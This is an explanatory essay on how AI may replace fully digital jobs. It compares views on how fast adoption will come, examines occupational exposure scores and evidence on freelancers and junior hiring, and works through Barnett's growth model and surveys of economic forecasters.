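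Salesforce, a business-software company, reported a bigger cut. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that AI agents had let it cut its support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000. The company said it no longer needed to fill vacant support jobs and had moved hundreds of people into other work, such as sales. Salesforce sells these agents to other firms, so its account also promotes its own product.

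### Would adoption be sudden?

Aschenbrenner expects little change for a while and then a jump. AI that can do only part of a job takes "tons of schlep" to use, meaning tedious work to change procedures and connect systems. A drop-in worker would avoid most of this. He thinks it could arrive before firms have finished adapting to the earlier tools, which would make the rise in economic value "somewhat discontinuous".

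In the support-desk example, an integration cost of $500,000 makes AI worthwhile for a big call centre but not for a firm with one representative. If a drop-in AI worker cut that cost to $5,000, the small firm would recover it in two months. Large and small employers would then all have a reason to replace workers at about the same time.

Aschenbrenner argues from costs and offers no data on adoption. The best evidence for his argument may be how quickly programmers adopted coding agents, which work with the files and tools programmers already use.

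Narayanan and Kapoor expect the change to take decades. In their account, a new capability must first become a product, then people must start using it, and finally organisations, laws and professions must adapt, which is the slowest stage. Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners first swapped their steam engines for electric ones and gained little. The large gains came when they rearranged the whole factory around small motors, which took about 40 years and required new ways of training and hiring workers.

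They also point to software engineering, where AI is unusually capable, adoption has been fast and regulation is light. They cite a study by Federal Reserve economists that found employment is still growing even there, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. They explain this by dividing the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something that people can answer for. AI has taken over much of the building. They argue that better AI won't end people's role in the other two, because firms will want people to make the decisions that distinguish them from competitors, and society can insist that a person remains accountable.

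The electricity comparison probably overstates the delay for fully digital jobs. Factory owners had to replace buildings and machinery, while a support department mostly has to change software, permissions and procedures. An AI able to do any remote job could also do much of the redesign itself, which an electric motor could not. New companies could also start with AI and no support staff, and the pace of replacement would then depend on how quickly they won customers from older firms.

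The software evidence has a different weakness. It comes from tools that still need an engineer, so it applies to Aschenbrenner's slow period and can't test his prediction of what happens afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that accountability isn't a capability, so no model release can supply it. That argument is convincing for auditors and doctors but less so for support representatives. Their other claim, that people will always have more valuable decisions to move on to, assumes that AI won't learn to make those decisions too, which is what's in dispute.

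Telephone operators are a closer historical parallel than factories, because a machine took over the central task of a common job. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied how the American telephone company AT&T replaced operators with automatic switching. Inventors had developed the technology by the 1890s, but AT&T began using it widely only around 1920 and didn't finish until the late 1970s. The operators' work was connected to almost every other part of the business, so the company had to adapt both the machines and itself before automation could work. Automation was also profitable only in large markets at first, and it spread as costs fell.

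In any one city, however, the number of young women working as operators fell abruptly, by 50 to 80 percent, when the local exchange switched over. Later groups of young women found other work, including in offices and restaurants, but the operators who lost their jobs were more likely to be in lower-paid work or out of work ten years later. So adoption can be sudden for the workers at each employer and still take half a century across a country. AI might well follow the same pattern much faster, because a software company can supply thousands of employers at once, while AT&T had to install equipment in each exchange.

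### Firms that already work remotely

If integration is the main obstacle, firms used to remote work should adopt AI faster, because their staff already work through shared documents and chat, and much of what a new employee needs to know is in writing. Schubert (2025) tested this in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, using nearly all US online job advertisements from January 2010 to September 2024.

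Schubert compared firms by how strongly local conditions, such as long commutes or competitors that offered remote work, pushed them towards it during the pandemic. Comparing remote firms directly with others would be misleading, since a technically advanced firm might adopt both remote work and AI. He found that a remote share 10 percentage points higher caused firms to raise the share of their hiring that mentioned generative AI skills by at least 0.6 points by 2024. Between occupations in the same firm, the difference was 2.2 points.

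He also found that after ChatGPT's release, remote hiring fell about 19 percent at the tenth of firms whose work generative AI could automate most, compared with firms that had followed similar trends before the release. Hiring for other positions also fell, but by less.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Your Remote Job May Help AI Replace You* takes the findings to mean that remote workers may have made it easier for AI to replace them. But Schubert suggests that AI takes over routine work and leaves people with decisions that benefit from a manager's help, which is easier to give in an office. If so, some of the lost remote jobs could become office jobs.

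The study supports Aschenbrenner's view that existing digital systems make AI easier to adopt. It also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the firms that moved fastest were building on years of earlier changes. However, job advertisements show which skills firms look for, not whether AI has filled anyone's job. The data also end in September 2024, before most agents that could work alone for hours were released.

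## Which occupations are most exposed first

AI will probably replace whole workers in fully digital jobs before it does in physical ones, largely because robots are expensive. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform three quarters of physical tasks in the US, mostly in limited settings, but that they can compete with people on cost for only 0.3 percent of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. Among digital jobs, the order depends more on whether an employer can hand all of the work to AI than on how much of it AI can speed up.

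### How many jobs are fully digital

*How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020), the best-known count, estimated in the first months of the pandemic that people could do 37 percent of US jobs entirely from home. Those jobs accounted for 46 percent of wages, so they paid about 45 percent more on average than other jobs. Dingel and Neiman used O*NET's worker surveys to rule out occupations where working from home seemed implausible, such as those where most people work outdoors every day.

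Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, got a much smaller number. He had the AI model GPT-4o label every task in O*NET as remote or not, and checked a small random sample himself. About 34 percent of tasks were remote, but only 13 percent of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labeled remote. When he considered only the top three tasks, the figure rose to 18 percent.

Barnett thinks the two counts differ mainly because they had different purposes. During the pandemic, a doctor who saw patients by video was working from home, even if the care was worse. Barnett wanted to know which tasks an AI agent with a computer might take over, so he needed a stricter standard. Dingel and Neiman themselves see 37 percent as an upper bound, according to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*

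The gap between 34 percent of tasks and 13 percent of occupations has a different cause: a single in-person task disqualifies an occupation. If remote tasks were scattered at random, only about 0.5 percent of occupations would have five remote tasks out of five (0.34⁵). The actual share is far higher because remote tasks cluster in certain occupations, which are the ones where AI could take over all the work.

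For whole-worker substitution, 13 percent is therefore a better starting point than 37 percent, but it is still rough. It is a share of occupations, not workers, and an occupation can employ a few thousand people or a few million. O*NET lists about 20 tasks per occupation, so some of the 13 percent probably have an in-person duty further down the list. But many individual jobs are fully digital even though their occupation isn't, such as answering billing questions from home.

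### How researchers score exposure

Most exposure scores use the same O*NET tasks and rate what AI could do with each. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues set the pattern in 2023 with *GPTs are GPTs*, which rated tasks by whether a language model could at least halve the time they take without lowering quality. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. The paper found that 80 percent of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and 19 percent had half or more, according to the AI company Cohere (2026).

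An occupation's score is the average of its task scores. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, weight each task by the time workers spend on it:

exposure = Σ πᵢβᵢ,

where πᵢ is the share of working time that goes to task *i* and βᵢ is the task's score. Suppose a support representative spends 40 percent of the day on tasks that a chatbot alone could speed up enough, 40 percent on tasks that would also need new software, and 20 percent on neither. The job scores 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

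Even the maximum exposure score of 1 would mean only that AI could halve the time each task takes, and a firm might still need a person for the rest of the work.

The 0.5 in the formula was also chosen rather than measured. The representative's job scores 0.4 if software that nobody has built yet gets no credit, and 0.8 if it gets full credit. Mouchel and colleagues tried different values on the whole US workforce. They compared the 2023 scores with a new index of their own. To build it, they had seven AI models rate each task using recent news and research, then adjusted the index to match observed use of Claude.

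| Credit for tasks that need extra software | US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5, 2023 scores | Same, new index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 8.6 million |
| Half (the usual choice) | 36.2 million | 30.1 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 45.0 million |

The number of workers counted as exposed in the 2023 scores varies more than 13-fold with no change in what AI can do. Some occupations' scores also changed greatly between the two indexes. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. These changes seem sensible because the new index takes more account of work that people must do in person or in real time.

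Exposure scores also depend on which AI model does the rating. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (2026), Yin, Vu and Persico gave three leading models the same tasks and instructions, and the average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14 to 51 percent depending on the model, Yin writes in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026). Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*

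### Scores from actual use

Anthropic tried to fix some of this by looking at how people use its model. Its measure, called observed exposure, counts a task only if it was feasible under the 2023 scores and appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. Tasks that people hand over completely get full weight, and tasks they work on with Claude get half.

Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75 percent of their work, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers, who type information from documents into databases, had 67 percent coverage. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks and bartenders, had none. Claude covered 33 percent of tasks across computer and mathematical occupations, although language models could in theory speed up 94 percent.

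An earlier measure is more useful for whole jobs. In January 2026, Anthropic estimated how much of each occupation Claude could do, accounting for how often it succeeded at each task and how important the task was to the job. By this measure, data entry keyers and database architects stood out as occupations where Claude could do large parts of the work well.

Usage data is limited because Claude's users are not a representative sample of workers. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4 percent of US employment, but *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that they account for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of those through its enterprise channel. A call centre that uses another company's AI does not appear in Anthropic's data. Neither does a worker whom AI has already replaced, unless that AI runs on Claude. Yin and Ogut conclude that scores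 based on usage data are better at detecting AI that helps its users than AI that replaces people.

The International Labour Organization (ILO) relied more on human opinion. For *Generative AI and jobs* (2025), its researchers asked 1,640 workers in Poland how far AI could automate 2,861 tasks, then had international experts review the answers. Párraga Pérez (2025), in *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*, reports that about 25 percent of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure, but only 3.3 percent are in the highest category, which is mostly clerical work. The 3.3 percent figure is more relevant to replacing whole workers, although the ILO expects AI to transform most exposed jobs, not eliminate them.

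### How well the scores predict job losses

Exposure scores have a poor record as forecasts. In the 2010s, an influential study by Frey and Osborne asked machine-learning experts which occupations computers could automate. ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) points out that the experts assumed computers would remain unable to do creative and social work. Their scores tend to be higher for low-paid occupations (a correlation with wages of −0.56), whereas the 2023 scores tend to be higher for well-paid ones (0.42).

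Later tests against actual outcomes have had mixed results. Occupations with more observed exposure have slightly weaker official growth projections. The projections are 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 additional points of coverage in Anthropic's data. But projections are forecasts too. Yin and Ogut also found that reweighting Claude's users to match the workforce shrinks this relationship by 45 percent. In their estimates of effects on employment since 2022, switching from Claude's consumer data to its enterprise data reversed the sign of the result.

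Anthropic compared unemployment rates among the quarter of workers with the most observed exposure to AI and the 30 percent with none. The gap between the two groups barely changed after ChatGPT's release. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and Simon, 2026) reports a decline that began before that release, so ChatGPT can't have caused it.

The review *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes earlier work by Frank and colleagues in which no single score predicted unemployment risk well, but a weighted combination of several explained about 30 percent of the variation in that risk between occupations. The combined score is useful for deciding which occupations to watch, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained, and unemployment risk doesn't measure whether AI can fill the job.

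### What moves a job up the order

If exposure alone is a poor guide, then which fully digital jobs AI replaces first must depend on other features of the work. Seven seem to matter most.

AI learns an occupation's work more quickly when developers can check its output automatically, as they can by running a program against tests. Developers also need plenty of examples to train it on. People have published enormous amounts of code and translated text, but there is no comparable record of how a good account manager decides which client to call.

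The next two affect how easily a firm can hand the work over. Short, self-contained assignments are easier to delegate, and so are jobs whose procedures are already in writing. Being self-contained probably matters more than being short, because AI did no worse on the longer projects in the Remote Labor Index, where the brief and files included everything needed. Anthropic's June usage report (Anthropic, 2026) also supports this, since Claude had the least to decide for itself in calculations, translations and direct questions, where the request largely determines the answer.

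The next factors are pay and liability. An occupation with a large total wage bill attracts more AI products because developers can spread their costs over many customers. High pay per worker also increases exposure because it leaves employers more room to pay for checking the AI's work. High liability reduces exposure because someone has to answer for mistakes, and in some professions the law requires that person to be qualified.

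The last feature is whether firms already outsource the work. A firm that does has already written down what it wants, agreed on a price and found a way to judge the result. It can also switch to AI by letting a contract lapse, without laying anyone off.

The table applies these features to six kinds of work, starting with the one AI is most likely to take over first. The order is a judgement that can't yet be tested, because AI hasn't replaced the whole workforce of any large occupation.

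| Work | What moves it up | What holds it back | Current evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry and bookkeeping | Checkable against documents; written rules; often outsourced | Missing records; someone must answer for the accounts | Anthropic finds 67% coverage for data entry; AI models disagree about accountants |
| Translation | Vast training data; the text contains most of what is needed; many freelancers | Clients often can't check it; mistakes in contracts or medicine are costly | A task that users leave almost entirely specified, according to Anthropic |
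| Customer support | Scripts; large wage bill; often outsourced | Disputes, upset callers and authority over refunds | Second-highest observed exposure; Klarna's AI handles 80% of chats |
| Graphic design | Self-contained briefs; low liability; many freelancers | Quality is hard to check automatically; clients change their minds | Claude Fable 5.2 passed 41.3% of the Remote Labor Index, which includes much design |
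| Software development | Checkable; vast training data; high pay | Deciding what to build; reviewing it; growing demand | 75% coverage for programmers, but experienced developers still in demand |
| Legal work | Plentiful documents; high pay | Professional liability; court appearances; confidential facts | Mouchel and colleagues raise paralegals to 0.86 and cut court reporters to 0.21 |

Data entry is the clearest case of early exposure. The job has one main task, the output can be checked against the source document, and a firm with complete records has little use for more data entry. Bookkeeping comes a little later because bookkeepers also have to chase missing receipts and ask why a payment looks wrong. Computers had already taken over much of the routine bookkeeping before generative AI existed, so the remaining work is harder than the job title suggests.

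Customer support could easily rank higher or lower. A firm whose customers mostly ask where their parcel is may stop needing representatives well before data entry jobs disappear elsewhere, while a bank's complaints desk may need people for many years. Klarna's slow progress in automating its remaining chats is a reason for caution.

A single score for legal work can mislead because it covers both paralegals, who spend much of their time on documents, and lawyers, who also have to represent clients in court. Mouchel and colleagues score legal occupations at 0.60, compared with 0.49 in the 2023 ratings, and law is one of only two fields they score higher than those ratings did. But lawyers are still personally responsible for their advice, so AI is more likely to replace paralegals than the lawyers who sign the paralegals' work.

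### Freelancers and outsourcing

If outsourced work goes first, the effect should appear early on freelance websites, because a client can replace a freelancer by not posting the next job. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou looked for this effect in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024). After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the occupations it affected most got about 2 percent fewer jobs a month on a large platform and earned about 5 percent less, and a strong record of past work did not protect them.

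Those effects are small, but they date from the technology's first months, when it was much weaker. They also don't show that AI did whole projects alone. Some clients probably used ChatGPT to write the text themselves, so the freelancer lost the contract but a person still did the work. The Remote Labor Index is better evidence of whether AI can complete projects alone, and in 2023 no AI would have passed more than a few of its projects.

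Larger companies report something similar. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs in the US, but contractors, especially those offshore, were coming under pressure first, according to Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026). Anthropic chose the companies for variety, and all were its customers, so we can't infer from the interviews how common this is.

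India and the Philippines do a great deal of the world's outsourced programming and call-centre work, so they are the obvious places to look for these losses. US payroll data would miss them because the workers are employed by other companies abroad. Interviews with American buyers show that clients are cutting contracts, but not how many Indian or Filipino workers have lost their jobs or found other clients.

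National exposure figures can also hide the risk, because an occupation can involve different tasks in different countries. On the ILO index, 11 percent of employment in low-income countries is in exposed occupations, compared with 34 percent in high-income countries, according to Aix-Marseille University's *Generative AI and Jobs*. But in Anthropic's June survey of about 9,700 Claude users, estimates of the share of their own work that AI could already do were about 10 percentage points lower in high-income countries than elsewhere. One explanation is that firms in high-income countries send the most routine parts of a job abroad.

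Low wages, by contrast, make an occupation less exposed. GPT-6 Astra costs about $1.00 to run for a ten-minute ticket, far less than an American representative. But an offshore representative who costs the firm $6 an hour (an illustrative figure) also costs $1.00 for ten minutes, so the model would save nothing even before counting the cost of checking its work. Offshore work may therefore be among the last work worth handing over to AI, even if it is the easiest to hand over, at least until the price of running a capable model falls. At the pace of recent price cuts, that might take only a year or two.

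An earlier forecast also gives reason for caution. Anthropic notes that a prominent attempt to measure which American jobs firms could move abroad identified roughly a quarter as vulnerable, but most of those jobs were still growing healthily a decade later. Work that looks easy to move abroad when judged by a list of tasks often depends on things the list leaves out.

### Why software changes most but may not go first

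Programming tops Anthropic's list of occupations by observed exposure to AI, and it has probably changed more than any other occupation. It is still unlikely to disappear first, for three reasons.

One is the breadth of the job. US statistics separate computer programmers, who mainly write code, from the much larger group of software developers, who also design it. The 75 percent figure is for programmers. Besides writing code, developers have tasks such as finding out what users need and deciding whether a change is safe to release.

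Exposure also depends on demand. When software gets cheaper, firms want more of it, which can keep developers employed as long as each project still needs some human work. Cheaper data entry is less likely to protect jobs this way, because few firms need more of it than their documents require.

Third, AI's output needs human attention. Anthropic is a useful example because it can use its own best models as much as it likes. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. If six hours of agent time replaced even one hour of human work, a firm like this should hardly need engineers. Yet technical staff were 56 percent of employees, down from 61 percent, according to IT之家's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026), a Chinese news account of the study.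 Anthropic attributes the drop partly to growth in its business departments and partly to non-technical staff who now write their own software.

Employees now spend about 22 percent of their time managing Claude agents, more than double the share a year earlier. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Using more agents creates more work for the people who supervise them, though better models might reduce that work by writing less or by being reliable enough that nobody needs to read their output.

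Anthropic's account of itself calls for some scepticism, because the company sells AI agents and benefits if investors believe they transform a workplace. Researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the report's motives and framing as Anthropic prepared for an expected stock-market listing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). But that interest would lead Anthropic to exaggerate how many people AI can replace, so its claim that it still needs engineers is fairly credible.

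### Why junior posts may go before the occupation

The same study found a much bigger change among juniors, who fell from 27 percent of Anthropic's new technical hires in early 2025 to 9 percent, and from 21 percent of its technical staff to 14 percent. Because the company is growing fast, it may still employ more juniors than before, which would be true if its technical staff grew by more than half over that period. But juniors are now a smaller share of new hires than of existing staff, so their share of staff should keep falling.

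Junior work is easy to hand over for many of the same reasons as outsourced work. A senior colleague has already decided what needs doing, divided it into manageable tasks and planned to check the result. An AI agent can take over those tasks without anyone redesigning the senior colleague's job. In The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says the company is hiring more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Experienced researchers once needed a large team to run their experiments, and Claude now does much of that work.

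Workers also tend to see junior work as more exposed. In Anthropic's June survey, people in their first year put the share of their work that AI could do about 10 percentage points higher than people with at least 15 years of experience did. Over a third of respondents thought a junior colleague had a more than 60 percent chance of losing their job within a year. That is far more pessimistic than anything in the employment data, and the respondents are heavy users of AI, so their answers are better evidence of how people regard junior work than of what will happen to it.

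*AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two thirds of the 58 companies Anthropic interviewed were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the firm had eliminated the position. One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 percent after an AI agent began checking documents against its approval rules. Another decided it didn't need junior analysts because executives could now query the company's databases themselves using AI.

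The second company hasn't automated the analyst's whole job, because its executives now do some of the work. The firm has also lost a way of training juniors, which a list of tasks doesn't show. Neely points out that juniors learn what to question in a result by writing and defending such queries. An occupation can therefore lose its entry-level posts while its senior members have more work, which would fit the fall in young Americans' employment in exposed jobs.

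This arrangement can last only as long as the supply of experienced people lasts. If AI learns to do senior work before today's senior workers retire, firms won't need successors. If it doesn't, firms will have to start training beginners again, probably after several years in which few people entered the occupation.

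## What replacing digital workers would do to the economy

Once AI can do entire digital jobs, firms could run as many digital workers as they have chips for, regardless of how many people there are. How much richer that would make a country depends on how much a huge supply of accounting, software and customer support is worth when the supply of nurses, builders and drivers stays about the same. Estimates range from slightly faster growth to an economy more than ten times as large.

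### Barnett's growth model

In the essay that counted remote tasks, Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI also estimated how much the US economy would grow if AI automated all remote work and nothing else. He used a standard formula for how two kinds of work combine:

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Y is output, R is the amount of remote work, N is the amount of all other work, and A is overall productivity. Barnett sets α, the weight of remote work, at 0.34 because remote work makes up 34% of job tasks. The exponent ρ is related to σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work, by σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

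In this example, A, R and N all start at 1, so output is also 1, and AI then multiplies remote work (R) by 100. Barnett assumes that about half the displaced remote workers find other work. If 34 of every 100 workers were remote, 17 of them would join the 66 non-remote workers, raising N by 26 percent.

If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and output becomes 1/(0.34/100 + 0.66/1.26), or about 1.9. If σ is 10, ρ is 0.9, and output becomes (0.34 × 100^0.9 + 0.66 × 1.26^0.9)^(1/0.9), or about 31. The same calculation gives the rest of the table. (At σ = 1 the formula turns into R^0.34 × N^0.66.)

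| Elasticity σ | Output if remote work grows 100-fold | Output if it grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 12 |
| 2 | 17 | 132 |
| 4 | 26 | 241 |
| 10 | 31 | 303 |

When σ is below 1, in-person work limits how much output can grow. In the top row, having ten times as many digital workers adds almost nothing, and nearly half of the gain comes from people changing jobs, since output would rise only 1.5-fold if none of them did. Farming followed this pattern, as machines made food cheap but people didn't want unlimited amounts of it, and agriculture is now 1 to 2 percent of the US economy. When σ is above 1, this limit disappears and the automated work becomes more important, as textiles did in Britain during the Industrial Revolution.

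Barnett thinks the economy would probably grow tenfold. If that took a decade, it would mean growth of more than 25 percent a year. Even doubling over a decade would mean more than 7 percent a year, about three times the recent US rate.

If a third of the roughly 160 million US workers are remote, a hundredfold increase would require more than 5 billion digital workers. By the rough estimate given earlier, all the AI chips in the world could run about 290 million, or 5.4 times the number of US remote workers. With R at 5.4, output rises 1.7-fold if σ is 0.5 and 2.6-fold if σ is 10. Today's chips, if they all did this work, would therefore deliver most of the gain in the cautious case, but the thirtyfold gain would require nearly 20 times as much computing or much more efficient models.

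### How much the pandemic can tell us

Barnett's case for a high σ rests mainly on the pandemic. About a third of US workers switched to remote work in 2020, yet GDP fell only about 9 percent between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of that fall may have come from millions of people leaving work altogether. He argues that the switch should have reduced GDP far more if remote work were a poor substitute for in-person work. He also fitted the formula to US data since 2008 and got a σ of 12.9, which he says to take with "a huge grain of salt".

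The pandemic is a weak test of the model's assumption that more remote work can make up for less in-person work. Accountants who moved home were still doing accounting, so their move didn't show that more accounting can make up for fewer plumbers. The jobs that went remote were also the ones that could do so most easily, and the government was propping up spending at the time. Barnett himself points out that GDP may have missed a fall in the quality of services.

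He also considers whether output held up because a large share of work could always have been remote. He says this wouldn't change his conclusion, because a larger remote share also means that AI can automate more. The effect would still be in the same direction, but its size would change. If half of all work were remote and σ were 0.5, output could at most triple.

His other evidence is about skilled and unskilled labour. A review of 682 estimates from 72 studies found that most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between the two fell between 1 and 3. Journals seem to have favoured low estimates, so the true value may be nearer 4. This is more direct evidence of substitution between kinds of work, but skilled work is not the same as remote work, since a surgeon, for example, is highly skilled but can't work from home.

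Barnett's pessimistic value is 0.5, which economists often assume for food and other goods. Some estimates of how easily industries can replace one input with another are close to zero, so 0.5 isn't really a lower bound.

### How growth could hit a ceiling

A published reply to Barnett shows that output could hit a ceiling even if σ is 10 today. The formula treats σ as a constant, but σ could fall as one kind of work grows 100-fold, a change nobody has observed in any economy.

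Suppose accounting is 34 percent of the economy and bricklaying the other 66 percent. In-person work makes up a quarter of the inputs to accounting and three quarters of the inputs to bricklaying, and neither kind of firm can replace any of it with remote work. But customers switch very readily to whichever service gets cheaper. For small changes, this economy looks flexible, with an overall σ of about 10, because people buy more accounting and less bricklaying when remote work gets cheaper.

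In-person work is 58 percent of all inputs at the start (0.34 × 25 + 0.66 × 75). As remote work gets cheaper, the bricklayers move into the in-person part of accounting. Once they have all moved, output stops growing. Each 100 units of accounting need 25 units of in-person work, so the 58 units available support 232 units of accounting, about 2.3 times the original output.

The example shows that a σ measured during small changes, even if Barnett measured it correctly, isn't enough to establish that growth would be thirtyfold. It doesn't show that growth would stop at 2.3, because its numbers are deliberately extreme and other values in the same set-up let output grow about fiftyfold.

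Models of the whole economy that include bottlenecks also give different results. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, their productivity growth since then would have been 87 percent lower, so improving the machines that do already automated tasks adds little by itself. They find that if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when the last bottlenecks disappear.

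In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor argues that even this fast case, with growth of 13 percent in 2040, is too slow, and expects automation to come sooner, raising growth to at least 30 percent. A model by Davidson and colleagues, described in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), gives this objection some theoretical support, because growth in the model can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

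### AI that directs people

The ceiling also depends on how much work people can do in person, and AI might increase that without robots. Kaufman's *Teleoperated Humans* (2026) suggests that AI will increasingly tell people what to do, as satellite navigation already does for drivers. A novice wearing glasses with a camera could do much of an electrician's work while an AI watched and gave instructions. Kaufman expects this first in unlicensed trades such as heating and air conditioning, then among electricians, and much later in surgery, where timing is critical and mistakes can kill. Novices might do 90 percent of a trade's work and leave the rest to professionals.

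In Barnett's model, this would make it easier for displaced office workers to move into in-person jobs. With σ at 0.5, output would rise 2.3-fold if all of them moved, compared with 1.9-fold if half did. If AI's guidance also doubled what each in-person worker got done, output would rise about 4.5-fold.

Kaufman has little evidence so far. His main example is getting his own app into Apple's store by following an AI's instructions, and nearly all of that happened on a computer. But his idea weakens the assumption that physical work will stay a bottleneck until robots are cheap.

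Replacing digital workers would also move more people into physical work, which could lower wages. In *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, Körding and Marinescu divide the economy into intelligence work, which people can do remotely, and physical work. At first, cheap intelligence makes physical work more valuable, and wages tend to rise. Later, wages may fall as more people take physical jobs that depend on a limited stock of buildings and equipment. That stock can't grow quickly, since large US manufacturing projects take more than two years to build on average.

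Körding and Marinescu stress that the rise and fall isn't a prediction, because it depends on how easily intelligence can replace physical work. They do offer one useful condition. According to the abstract of their paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A new economic model of AI and automation* (2026), automation can lower wages only if the share of workers in intelligence jobs falls. (Their article says the share has to rise, but that doesn't fit the rest of the argument.)

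### What forecasters expect

Most forecasters expect far less than a doubling. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants about eight hours on average.

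Participants gave their overall forecasts and then forecasts for a world with rapid AI progress. In that world, by 2030 AI surpasses all freelance software engineers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers, and robots can help in any home or factory. The AI is also as cheap and reliable as people are today. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average.

| Group | GDP growth in the late 2040s, overall | With rapid AI progress | Labour force participation in 2050, overall | With rapid AI progress |
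|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The figures are medians. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6 percent in January 2025. An ageing population would lower it even without AI. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in the economists' rapid scenario, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

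The economists forecast that rapid AI progress would make the US economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than they otherwise expect. In Barnett's cautious case, it would be about 90 percent larger, even though he leaves out robots, which the economists' rapid scenario includes. The economists also expect business and analytical jobs to keep about the same share of the labour force, around 20 percent, two decades after AI has overtaken people at much of that work. Superforecasters expect the share to fall to 16 percent.

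The median forecasts leave out a lot of uncertainty. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full range of answers and found that, if AI progressed rapidly, there was roughly a one-in-seven chance that labor force participation would be below 45 percent in 2050. At that level, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce.

The *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (2026) from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts and scores them later, is more up to date. The hub's median forecasts on 5 December 2026 were as follows:

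| US employment compared with 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | −0.9% | −2.2% |
| All workers, if AI stops improving | +0.9% | +0.7% |
| Software developers | −6.7% | −10.4% |
| Financial specialists | −3.3% | −9.7% |
| Services sales representatives | −2.3% | −8.8% |
| Registered nurses | +7.7% | +11.8% |

The difference between the first two rows suggests that forecasters expect further AI progress to reduce the number of US jobs by about 3 percent by 2035. Metaculus defines the most vulnerable jobs as the three occupations with the largest expected losses, which are now developers, financial specialists and sales representatives. Their expected losses average 9.6 percent. In the hub's first round of forecasts, the figure for the most vulnerable jobs was 17.2 percent.

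That doesn't necessarily mean forecasters have become less worried, since only 45 to 61 people answered each of these questions and the medians vary a lot between surveys. For financial specialists, for example, the expected loss by 2035 grew from 2.8 percent in June to 9.7 percent in December. Forecasters collectively give a one-in-four chance that the number of developers will fall by more than 32 percent, and a similar chance that it will grow by more than 5 percent.

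Their median forecast is that developers' hourly pay will rise by nearly 10 percent. If AI took over much of the job and left the hardest parts to people, one would expect fewer developers with higher pay, so this isn't a forecast of whole-worker substitution.

### Doubt, slow adoption or slow adjustment?

People might make modest forecasts because they doubt AI will be able to do the work, or because they expect employers to be slow to use it or workers and the rest of the economy to be slow to adjust. Karger and colleagues' survey helps separate the first reason from the other two because it asked people to suppose that AI can do the work.

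The economists' doubts about AI's capability explain only a small part of their caution. When they assume rapid progress, their median forecast for growth in the late 2040s rises by only one percentage point. If Barnett's 1.9-fold gain arrived gradually between 2030 and 2050, it would add about 3.3 percentage points to annual growth. With ordinary growth of 2 percent, the total would be a little over 5 percent. The economists' forecast for the rapid scenario is well below that. The AI experts' forecast is almost the same, so they may differ from Barnett's cautious case mainly on how fast the gain arrives.

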